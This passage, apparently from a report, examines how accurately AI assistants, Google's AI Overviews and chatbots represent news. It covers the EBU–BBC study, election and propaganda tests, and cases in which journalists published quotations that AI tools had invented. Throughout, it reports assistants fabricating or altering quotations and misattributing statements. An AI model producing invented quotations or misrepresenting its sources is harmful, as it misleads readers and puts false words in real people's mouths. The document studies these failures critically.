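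In the second example, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked about the minerals agreement between Ukraine and the United States. ChatGPT said that President Volodymyr Zelensky had called the agreement "balanced and fair", but the words were those of Yulia Svyrydenko, his economy minister at the time. The article it cited named the correct speaker. The error matters politically because a president's praise for an agreement commits a government more than a minister's does. A reader who knew that both supported the deal would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

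The third example is about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Perplexity gave the BBC three quotations, two of them under the heading "Key Quotes". The BBC's journalist could not find two of the three in the cited articles or anywhere else, and Perplexity appears to have invented them. It attributed one to the union, complaining of an "assault on wages and working conditions", and the other to the city council, describing its support for affected staff. The third came from a real statement by Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, but Perplexity had replaced most of her words.

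| Graham's words in the BBC article | Perplexity's version |
|---|---|
| "can't afford to have" | "cannot withstand" |
| "savage pay cuts" | "drastic pay reductions" |
| "with no mitigation" | "without any compensation" |

The amount, up to £8,000, stayed the same. The wording would be acceptable as a paraphrase, apart from the last phrase, since "mitigation" could include help other than money. Inside quotation marks, it makes an angry union leader sound like an official. The invented council statement is worse because the council apparently never made the defence of its conduct attributed to it. The question about the strike was one of the BBC's extra questions, so the 12% doesn't include these errors.

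A small rewording can also change the point of a quotation. A German article from the broadcaster ZDF, on Turkey's application to join the European Union, quoted the European Parliament as saying that the membership criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the criteria "remain unmet", which turned a statement about the rules into a judgement about Turkey.

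Software could catch many of these errors by searching the cited article for the exact words in quotation marks. It would have flagged Graham's altered statement and the two invented quotations. It would have missed the error about Zelensky, because the words "balanced and fair" were in the article. It also would not work when an assistant translates a quotation from another language. To check attribution, the software would have to work out who is speaking at that point in the article, which is also the hard part of summarising a debate.

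### How far the results apply

In this test the assistants answered questions, whereas in most of the studies above a model summarized a text it was given. To answer a question, an assistant first has to find sources, and it can choose the wrong ones even if it reports them perfectly. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. The statement may well have been faithful to the article, but it was almost 20 years out of date.

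Among answers that used or named a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant error of fact or quotation. This is the report's best measure of unfaithfulness, though not its most prominent figure. It is still not a rate for ordinary summaries, because the assistants often combined several articles from different dates. When browsers summarised one open article in 2026, only 2.5% of their sentences contradicted it, though that rate is per sentence, not per answer.

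The wording of the prompts probably made some results worse. The organisers suspected that Gemini responded to the request "Use NPR sources where possible" by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Few people begin a question that way, so Gemini may make fewer false claims about sources in ordinary use. But the prompts and the lifted blocks gave the assistants better material than they would normally have. A person who asks the same question without naming a broadcaster may get an answer based on weaker sources, so accuracy in ordinary use could be higher or lower than in the test.

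Testing the free versions was a sensible way to estimate what most people see, but the results are less informative about the best models of the time. ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with GPT-5 in the free version before the results came out in October. The organisers had to fix the questions well in advance, so fewer of them covered stories that were still developing. Assistants tend to do badly on those stories, so the test may understate how often they are wrong about breaking news.

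The journalists worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. The EBU and its members want regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies and want more control over how assistants use their articles. CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Some of the ratings also reflect broadcasters' own standards. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because it considered "positive" a value judgement. Many readers would consider this a very small fault.

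This interest could have made the journalists stricter overall, but it can't easily explain the differences between assistants, because the ratings were blind. Outsiders can also easily verify the worst examples. Mixing in answers written by people would have been a better safeguard. In the 2020 test of faithfulness, BBC journalists' own introductions did about as badly as the best model, so it would be useful to know how a journalist's 150-word answer about Orbán would score on these five criteria.

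The share of answers with a significant problem also varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%, with about 120 answers in each set. If every set had the same true rate of 45%, about 95% of them would fall between 36% and 54%, so chance alone cannot explain the range. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) gives the German broadcaster's own figure as 53%, even though it asked its questions in English. Assistants may do worse with some languages or websites, and some newsrooms may be stricter than others. The organisers trained the journalists with shared examples to limit differences in strictness, but they did not design the test to compare countries and warned against using it that way.

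### The fall from 51% to 37%

The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from two rounds. In February 2025, it published a study of the same four assistants, based on answers from December 2024. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the rate ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article. The 13% is a share of quotations, so it can't be compared directly with the later 12%, which is a share of answers.

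The BBC's rate was 51% in the first round and 37% in the second. The second round's overall rate of 45% covers 22 broadcasters, so it can't be compared directly with the 51%.

| Significant problem | BBC, December 2024 (%) | BBC, May–June 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51 | 37 |
| Accuracy | 31 | 25 |
| Context | 22 | 13 |
| Opinion and fact | 12 | 3 |

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, including answers to the BBC's extra questions. A fall of 14 points is too large to be a likely result of chance, but the fall in accuracy problems is less certain. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

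√(0.31 × 0.69 / 362 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 237) = 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because four assistants answered each question and a difficult one could trip up all of them.

The two rounds also differed in ways unrelated to any improvement in the models. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some progress. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which would have made it easier. The method and definitions also changed slightly. It is hard to tell whether these differences cancel out.

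Most of the improvement in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate of significant problems fell from 46% to 25%. Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT's result is unsurprising, since it used GPT-4o in both rounds. Gemini's problems with context fell even further, from 36% to 5%, while its sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. Gemini gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, so its accuracy improved even though it attempted more questions.

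### Replies from the companies and later tests

DW quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, in reply to the first study, that the company helps ChatGPT's users "discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". The BBC's journalists had found those features unreliable, but the reply did not address the errors. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment after the second study.

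The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly. But it was still relying on the 2025 results in July 2026, when it asked a United Nations meeting on AI to recognise the role of public broadcasters (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The figures therefore describe assistants from a year and a half ago, and newer ones may do considerably better.

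The American midterm elections in November 2026 prompted several other tests. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes one by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure has the same weakness as the broadcasters' 45%, because it combines false statements with faults that may not mislead anyone.

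Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta, hoped the results would make AI companies give news more priority. In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Asking to review the data is reasonable, because a reported error rate means little until others can see what counted as an error.

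Questions about how to vote make a cleaner test, because a registration deadline is either right or wrong, but the result still depends heavily on how failure is defined. NPR reported on an October 2026 test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A month earlier, Nix (2026) had reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be true, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots improved in a month.

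The highest figure comes from a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%, which is the worst rate in the review, not an average. A guide also contains many more facts than the answer to a single question, so a chatbot has more chances to make a mistake.

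The States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common questions from voters. States United's *AI and Elections* describes the answers as incomplete and inconsistent, but improving in accuracy. The two services directed voters to official election information less than half the time. The broadcasters found the same weakness in sourcing, but it may matter more for voting questions, because a voter who reaches the state's own website will find the right deadline even if the chatbot got it wrong.

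## Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users can't turn the feature off, though after each search they can apply a filter that shows only links. Google warns on the same page that Overviews "can and will make mistakes". By the company's count, more than 2 billion people were seeing them by July 2025, so even a low error rate could mislead many people.

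### How Google makes an Overview

Google describes the process in its guide for website owners:

1. Google runs the person's search and several related ones at the same time. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns".
2. Its ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from its index of the web.
3. A version of Gemini combines information from those pages into one answer.
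4. The software adds links to pages that are meant to support the answer.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. Google argued in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language models might, because it designed them to show only information that high-quality web pages support.

AI Overviews can contain errors even when they cite sources, and combining several sources allows errors that can't arise when a model summarizes a single article. Suppose someone searches for news about the fuel tax, and Google retrieves a report of the minister's press conference and an article from the previous year, when the tax went up. An Overview might then read, "Fuel tax will rise by five cents in January, and the minister has not ruled out further increases." Each half of the sentence would have a linked page behind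 it, but the first half describes last year's increase, and nobody has announced a new one.

An Overview can also get a fact wrong when its sources disagree. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes one that gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. It had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

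### Where Overviews appear and what they cite

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested Google's claims in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an audit first released in May. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their software collected trending American searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and entered each one into Google using a fresh browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an Overview.

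Questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 39.8% for those beginning with "did". Only 7.5% of searches about politics produced one, compared with 26.6% of those about health. The low rate for politics fits Google's policy of withholding Overviews from some news searches, but the company doesn't publish its rules. Political searches may also have included fewer questions.

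The sample followed trending searches, so about half of the searches were about sport, and only 162 of the Overviews came from political searches. The results are therefore a better guide to Overviews in general than to political ones. All the searches came from one location in Virginia.

When the same search produced Overviews on different days, two consecutive Overviews had identical wording in only 0.06% of cases, so an error may be gone by the next day.

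The researchers rated sources using an existing credibility score for websites, which combines ratings by experts and the public on a scale from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The researchers compared the sites each Overview cited with the ordinary results for the same search.

| Ordinary results compared | Average score of sites cited in Overviews | Average score of ordinary results |
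|---|---|---|
| Top result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

On average, the sources in Overviews look much more credible than those on the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top few results, which people are most likely to open. Half of all first-page links led to social media and other sites with little editorial control, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. The credibility averages leave out about 40% of the links in Overviews and half of the ordinary links, because those sites have no credibility score.

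On average, 29.8% of the sites an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of results. The extra searches would explain this. The missing sites scored slightly higher than the others, but a person who reads only the ordinary results may never see them.

### Checking 98,020 claims

The researchers checked the Overviews claim by claim, much as others have done with summaries of single articles. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, extracted about 13 claims from each Overview, compared them with all the pages that Overview cited, and gave each claim one of five labels.

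| Label | Share of claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. A cited page reported this. |
| Loosely supported | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. The pages gave the previous year's time and the usual length. |
| Sources conflict | 1.4 | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. One page gave 2023 and another 2024. |
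| Contradicted | 2.7 | The Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon. A cited page explained that it would only loop around it. |
| Not mentioned | 7.0 | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. The pages named other sellers. |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims, or nearly one in nine, that the researchers counted as unsupported.

Two people checked the model's work. They found that 24 of the 1,379 claims it had extracted from 100 Overviews were faulty and that it had missed 273 other facts. They also reviewed 100 of its labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98, including all 60 labels for unsupported claims. But they used the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support on other pages.

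Of the 7,491 Overviews that the researchers could check, 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims were spread at random, the figure would be about 78% (1 − 0.89¹³). The lower figure suggests that unsupported claims cluster in the same answers, as the earlier estimate for browser summaries assumed. In 2.7% of Overviews, more than half of the claims lacked support.

The share of contradicted claims is close to the share of contradicted sentences in the browser summaries, but comparing them can't show whether combining sources causes more errors. A sentence may contain several claims, and several pages might support a claim in an Overview. The audit would also miss some errors that come from combining sources. For example, a checker could label "fuel tax will rise by five cents in January" as supported because it found the claim in last year's article.

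### Why unsupported does not mean false

The researchers tested whether the cited pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The claim about Coachella tickets may well be correct, even though none of the cited pages mentions AXS. The model could have learned such a fact in training or found it on a page that the Overview didn't cite. Even a contradicted claim can be true if the cited page is wrong or out of date.

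The audit also counted some claims as unsupported only because its software didn't read Facebook posts, YouTube videos or other social media. About 60% of the claims labelled "contradicted" or "not mentioned" came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That estimate is too low, because a video that supports a claim can't remove a contradiction on another cited page. Reclassifying only the claims labelled "not mentioned" gives about 6.7%.

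Cited pages can also change before anyone checks them. In the climate category, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims, mainly because many of the searches were for weather forecasts. Google had probably shown the right temperature, but the page had a new one by the time the software read it.

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, checking separately whether the answers were true and whether their sources supported them. It ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. The Decoder reports the results from before and after Google upgraded the model behind Overviews.

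| | Gemini 2, October 2025 (%) | Gemini 3, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 91 |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37 | 56 |

The second row is a share of the correct answers only, so about 51% of all Gemini 3 answers (0.91 × 0.56) were correct but not fully supported. Counting every unsupported answer as false would greatly exaggerate the error rate.

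Oumi's 56% isn't directly comparable to the audit's 11%, because it is a percentage of whole answers rather than single claims. The closest figure in the audit is 58.1%, the share of Overviews with at least one unsupported claim. Oumi and the audit used different questions and checking software, so the similarity between 56% and 58.1% may be partly a coincidence.

Oumi's software may also have been too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same checker, HallOumi, to study medical Overviews and compared its verdicts with human coders' on 100 statements. The coders agreed with it on 81. In 16 of the other 19 cases, they found support where the software had found none. The paper therefore treats the software's raw support rates as lower bounds. If Oumi's version made the same kind of mistake, fewer than 56% of the correct answers lacked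 full support.

Google told the New York Times that Oumi's study had "serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. This is a fair objection to using 9% as an error rate for ordinary searches, especially since SimpleQA was built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. But it doesn't explain why support fell after the upgrade, because both rounds used the same benchmark.

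NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes Google's reply to the audit by Xu and colleagues. Google said that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and can run related searches that go beyond the original question, then combine the results. But the researchers had compared each claim with every cited page they could read, so the use of several pages can't explain much of the gap. If the information came from a page the Overview didn't cite, the reader still has no way to check it.

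Xu and colleagues concluded that Overviews perform better than critics often claim and worse than Google's public statements suggest. Both conclusions seem right. Support was highest for health (94.8% of claims) and politics (93.7%), two subjects where errors can do serious harm. But Google had said that it designed Overviews to show only supported information, and even by the more generous count, 6.7% of claims lacked support.

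After the researchers collected their data, Google announced that it would put more links near the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This should make unsupported claims easier to spot, but it won't make them rarer unless Google also changes how the model writes.

### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

If the cited page is propaganda, a faithful summary will spread it. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how well chatbots and search engines handled false stories. They wrote two questions about each of 15 stories that China, Iran, Russia or their supporters had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the story was true.

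After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When asked the leading question of why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot tested and Google's AI Overview pointed out that the premise was wrong.

The team put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). NPR then asked three things about each machine-written answer:

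1. Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or challenge the false premise directly?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

NPR counted three yeses as a debunking, three noes as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. A page of search results failed only if all the relevant links repeated the false story uncritically.

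Chatbots debunked the foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), while search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). Most of the remaining chatbot answers were muddled.

The standard for search results was lenient in that a page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if the reader was more likely to open a different one. But the count of complete failures also left out muddled chatbot answers, some of which could mislead. With only 15 stories, the difference between 6.7% and 15% is suggestive at best.

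The summaries above the search results debunked most of the stories, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed to challenge the stories more often than the ordinary links did. Results differed widely among the three search engines whose summaries NPR analysed. Google's Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the story most of the time. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. The test therefore gives much more reason to distrust Bing's summaries than Google's.

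Google evidently didn't apply its caution about current events to these questions, even though all of them concerned claims from roughly the previous eight months. An Overview that corrects a false story is more useful than no Overview, but the policy that allows the correction also allows the failures.

Google told NPR that its products had performed well but that it disagreed with the method, because many "failed" answers provided useful context and links. It also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and said it had already updated some of the answers. The questions can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary searches, but they resemble what someone might type after seeing one of these stories on social media. A link to a correct page helps only if that person opens it. Microsoft replied that it encourages users to check the sources, and the failed searches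 NPR shared with the company no longer produce a summary.

A chatbot can repeat a false story under the name of a trusted outlet. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation of the figures, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Those caveats questioned the number of soldiers, not whether Le Point had published the story.

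Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who studies digital political persuasion, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. A false story may therefore be most dangerous in its first hours, before journalists have published anything that could correct it.

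## A machine summary printed as a politician's words

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times ran an article by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, with a quotation attacking members of Parliament who had joined the governing Liberals. The article attributed the quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the opposition Conservatives, but an AI tool had written it. People who read an AI Overview or a summarised phone alert are looking at a machine's text, even if they don't realise it, whereas this article presented the machine's text as a politician's words. In terms of the formula, the tool misled only one reader, the reporter, but she passed its error on to everyone who read her article.

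### What the Times printed and what Poilievre said

The article described how Prime Minister Mark Carney had gained a majority, partly by persuading five opposition members to "cross the floor" to his party. On May 1, 17 days after publication, the Times replaced the quotation with one from a speech Poilievre gave in April. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, prints both quotations in full.

| | Printed on April 14 | Restored on May 1 |
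|---|---|---|
| Occasion | A speech in March | A speech in April |
| Description of defectors | "turncoats" | Members who go back on their word to constituents |
| What should happen | They should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow" | "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" |
| Who would act | The defectors | Their constituents |
| Reason | Voters had not chosen a Liberal at the general election | It would stop "dirty backroom Liberal deals" from deciding the country's future |

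Both versions criticise the defectors, but in the false one the Conservative leader demands that particular people resign at once, while in the real one the leader proposes giving voters a general power to remove any member who changes parties. The article would have misled readers about what the leader would do about floor crossing.

The real words probably come from a press conference in Richmond, British Columbia, on April 9, the day after a fourth Conservative had announced her move to the Liberals. According to a Canadian Press report published by CJME, Poilievre made the same proposal there, that constituents should be able to petition to force a by-election, but stopped short of promising to try to ban floor crossing. In CTV News' *Poilievre deflects question on leadership after another Conservative MP defects to Liberals*, he accuses the latest defector of "going back on her word"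 and Carney of "backroom dirty deals". The match is close, but the link to this press conference is an inference because the Times called the occasion a speech.

These reports also help explain why the false quotation was believable. Poilievre was angry about the defections and used harsh language about them, so "turncoats" sounded like something he would say.

In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times described the false remark as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's "views about Canadian politics" that the tool had rendered as a quotation. The note added that he hadn't called the defectors turncoats in the April speech. That doesn't prove he never used the word elsewhere.

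A Times spokesperson told The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, not to summarise them (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*). According to the spokesperson, the tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with a summary that looked like quotations transcribed from it. The Times would not name the tool and has not published its full output, so outsiders can't tell whether it distorted something Poilievre had said or made up a position for him.

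### Where a check would have caught it

There were at least six points at which somebody, or some software, could have caught the error:

1. When the tool produced the quotation, software could have searched a transcript of the linked video for the exact words, as it could for the quotations in AI assistants' answers.
2. The reporter could have played the video.
3. The date was a warning. She had asked for the most recent remarks, but the article attributed the quotation to March, and Poilievre had spoken to reporters about defections only five days before publication.
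4. She could have searched the web for the quotation. If a party leader had told defectors to resign "tonight", other news outlets would probably have reported it.
5. An editor could have asked where the quotation came from.
6. After publication, the Times could have acted on a reader's question.

Playing the video was the only one of these checks that would have settled the matter without new software. This can be slow, because a reporter may have to watch a whole speech to confirm that a sentence isn't in it. On a day when the government had just won its majority, the tool's apparent transcript would have looked like a way to save that time.

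The fifth check, an editor's review, should have been routine. The Times's AI policy, as Cyca quotes it, requires any newsroom use of generative AI to start with "factual information vetted by our journalists" and editors to review the result. But an editor who reads a plausible quotation in a bureau chief's article can't see that it came from an AI tool, so reviewing the finished article is a weak safeguard unless the reporter discloses the use of AI or the editor asks about it. The editors' note mentioned only the reporter's failure to check.

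The sixth check nearly worked. On April 15, the day after publication, a reader named Iris replied to the reporter's Bluesky post about the article. Iris hadn't found the quotation in Poilievre's March speeches and asked where it came from. The Times corrected the article 16 days later and blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly, which implies that Iris's question did lead to the correction. A reader's question is a safeguard only if someone at the newspaper sees it, and a newspaper can't expect its reporters to read every reply on every social network.

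One reader caught the error within a day, using only public speeches. This is good evidence that readers can catch such an error, but not that most do. Iris had to doubt the quotation first and then look through a month of speeches. Cyca argues that most people who would ever see the article had read it before the correction and will probably never learn that the quotation was false. That seems right, since people mostly read news within a few days and the editors' note is at the bottom of the page. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation also appeared on page A7 of the printed newspaper, and printed copies can't be updated.

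Cyca also thinks the Times treated the new error too lightly, and compares the case with that of Jayson Blair, who left the paper in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting. The comparison is fair as far as readers are concerned, since they got a made-up quotation both times, but less fair to the reporter, because Blair knew his details were false and nothing suggests that she did.

The Times later emailed its freelancers to remind them not to submit anything containing AI-generated content. Pugliese published the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. The email was worded as a periodic reminder and didn't mention Poilievre. A staff bureau chief made the Poilievre error, so a stricter rule for freelancers would not have prevented it.

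### Other quotations that nobody said

The Belgian journalist Peter Vandermeersch took false quotations from summaries and published them in his newsletter about journalism. He had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and then chief executive of the Irish branch of its owner, Mediahuis. In March 2026 NRC published an investigation by Menno van den Bos, who found that 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts contained quotations he could not verify. According to Euronews (2026), there were dozens of these quotations, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never said the words.

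Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, which Tobitt lists as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, and worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". He thought he should have presented the words as paraphrases instead of quotations. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people he misquoted, convincingly disputes this. In a post about a special issue of CJR, Vandermeersch had quoted eight people, but none of the quotations appeared in the issue, and van den Bos couldn't find them anywhere else. If there was no original statement to paraphrase, removing the quotation marks would still have left an invented opinion attributed to a real person.

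The same test applies to the Times article. If it had used the paraphrase "Poilievre said the defectors should resign immediately" instead of a quotation, it would still have misreported what he proposed in April.

The CJR writer also spent some time searching for anything she might have said about "immersive knowledge", the subject of her supposed quotation. Proving a quotation false can take far longer than inventing it, because if there is no original to compare it with, a reader has to search everything the person has said and still can't be certain.

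Vandermeersch had noticed in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, but he did not correct them. Some of his posts had also appeared in Mediahuis newspapers. The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph removed the posts they had published, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026), and Mediahuis suspended him as a fellow in journalism and society.

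In August 2025 Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, used a false quotation in a major speech and attributed it to the journalist Elina Pahnke. She later apologised. One of the Swedish headlines collected in the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* traces the quotation to a search with an AI tool. The OECD's own description names the tool as ChatGPT, but that description is labelled as AI-generated, so this detail is less certain. People listening to a speech are even worse off than newspaper readers, because they can't stop to look up a quotation and may never hear the apology.

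Tobitt also reports that a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles. The input didn't include that article, and the tool made up the results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist.

Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica wanted exact quotations from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. The first tool he used would not process the post, which described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He published the paraphrase as quotation without checking it against the post, and Ars Technica fired him.

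| Case | Person or people misquoted | What the user wanted from the tool | Did the tool have the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Opposition leader | A search for recent remarks | Unclear, though it linked to a video |
| Vandermeersch | Media commentators and others | Summaries of reports | Apparently, at least for some |
| Busch | Journalist | A search | Unclear |
| Berlingske | Experts | A summary of earlier quotations | No |
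| Ars Technica | Software engineer | Exact passages from a blog post | Yes |

Searching adds a risk that summarising doesn't have, since the tool may fail to find a suitable remark and supply one anyway. The Ars Technica case shows that a tool can still produce false quotations when given the right text. In all five cases, the false words reached the public because nobody had compared them with an original.

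The Times's editors thought the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Ars Technica has since written a stricter rule, which forbids its reporters to use AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. The material has to come from interviews, transcripts, statements or documents that the reporter has reviewed. This seems the better rule for quotations, because it also covers invented opinions. It should still allow a reporter to find a speech with an AI tool, as long as she takes the words from the speech itself.

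Rules work only if people follow them, though, and journalists at Ars Technica and Berlingske broke their newsrooms' rules. Politiken, another Danish newspaper, had a tool that wrote fact boxes from its own archive, and the paper required a person to approve each one. In 2025 somebody used an open AI tool instead, nobody checked the result, and the paper published false claims about an author's books and prizes.

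### An experiment with 300 documents

We can't tell from scandals how often the tools make such errors. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on finding answers in a large set of documents, which reporters often have to do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers.

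They wrote five queries. The broadest asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for those in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran each query in each tool with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. The tests took place in July and August 2025 with paid subscriptions, using GPT-5 in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

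Gemini received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM first retrieved relevant passages, and NotebookLM also cited passages in its answers.

One of the researchers then read all 40 answers sentence by sentence, marked any hallucinations and graded each one as mild (a questionable superficial detail), moderate (a plausible but false statement) or alarming (a fundamental distortion or complete invention).

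| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Share (%) | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 13 | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the counts that its table gives for ChatGPT and Gemini. The paper's description of its method supports the table, and so does the arithmetic. The table implies 4 × 1.5 + 6 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 36 hallucinations. The paper reports five alarming hallucinations, or 14% of the total, which matches 36. With the counts swapped, the total would be 31 and the share 16%. The 40% rates are the same either way.

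Forty answers are too few to rank the tools with confidence. If the 12 faulty answers had been spread randomly among the 40, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer about 7% of the time. Much of the difference also comes from one query, a request to compare the Supreme Court's ruling with a Washington Post article about the case. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on it with every set of documents, which accounts for five of their ten faulty answers. On the other four queries, 5 of their 20 answers were faulty (25%), compared with at most 2 of NotebookLM's 12 (17%).

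The experiment by Hagar and colleagues can't support their conclusion that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. They describe their results as directional, not as precise error rates, and the models are more than a year old. NotebookLM's citations are still a good reason to prefer it, because they make its answers easier to check.

The tools often added interpretations that the documents didn't support, but rarely invented people or figures. The unsupported interpretations were of two kinds. Some described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, such as by saying an article was "written for a general audience". Others presented opinions as facts, which the researchers call attribution drift. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing that TikTok was dangerous became a plain statement of fact. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as"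 but didn't say who saw it that way.

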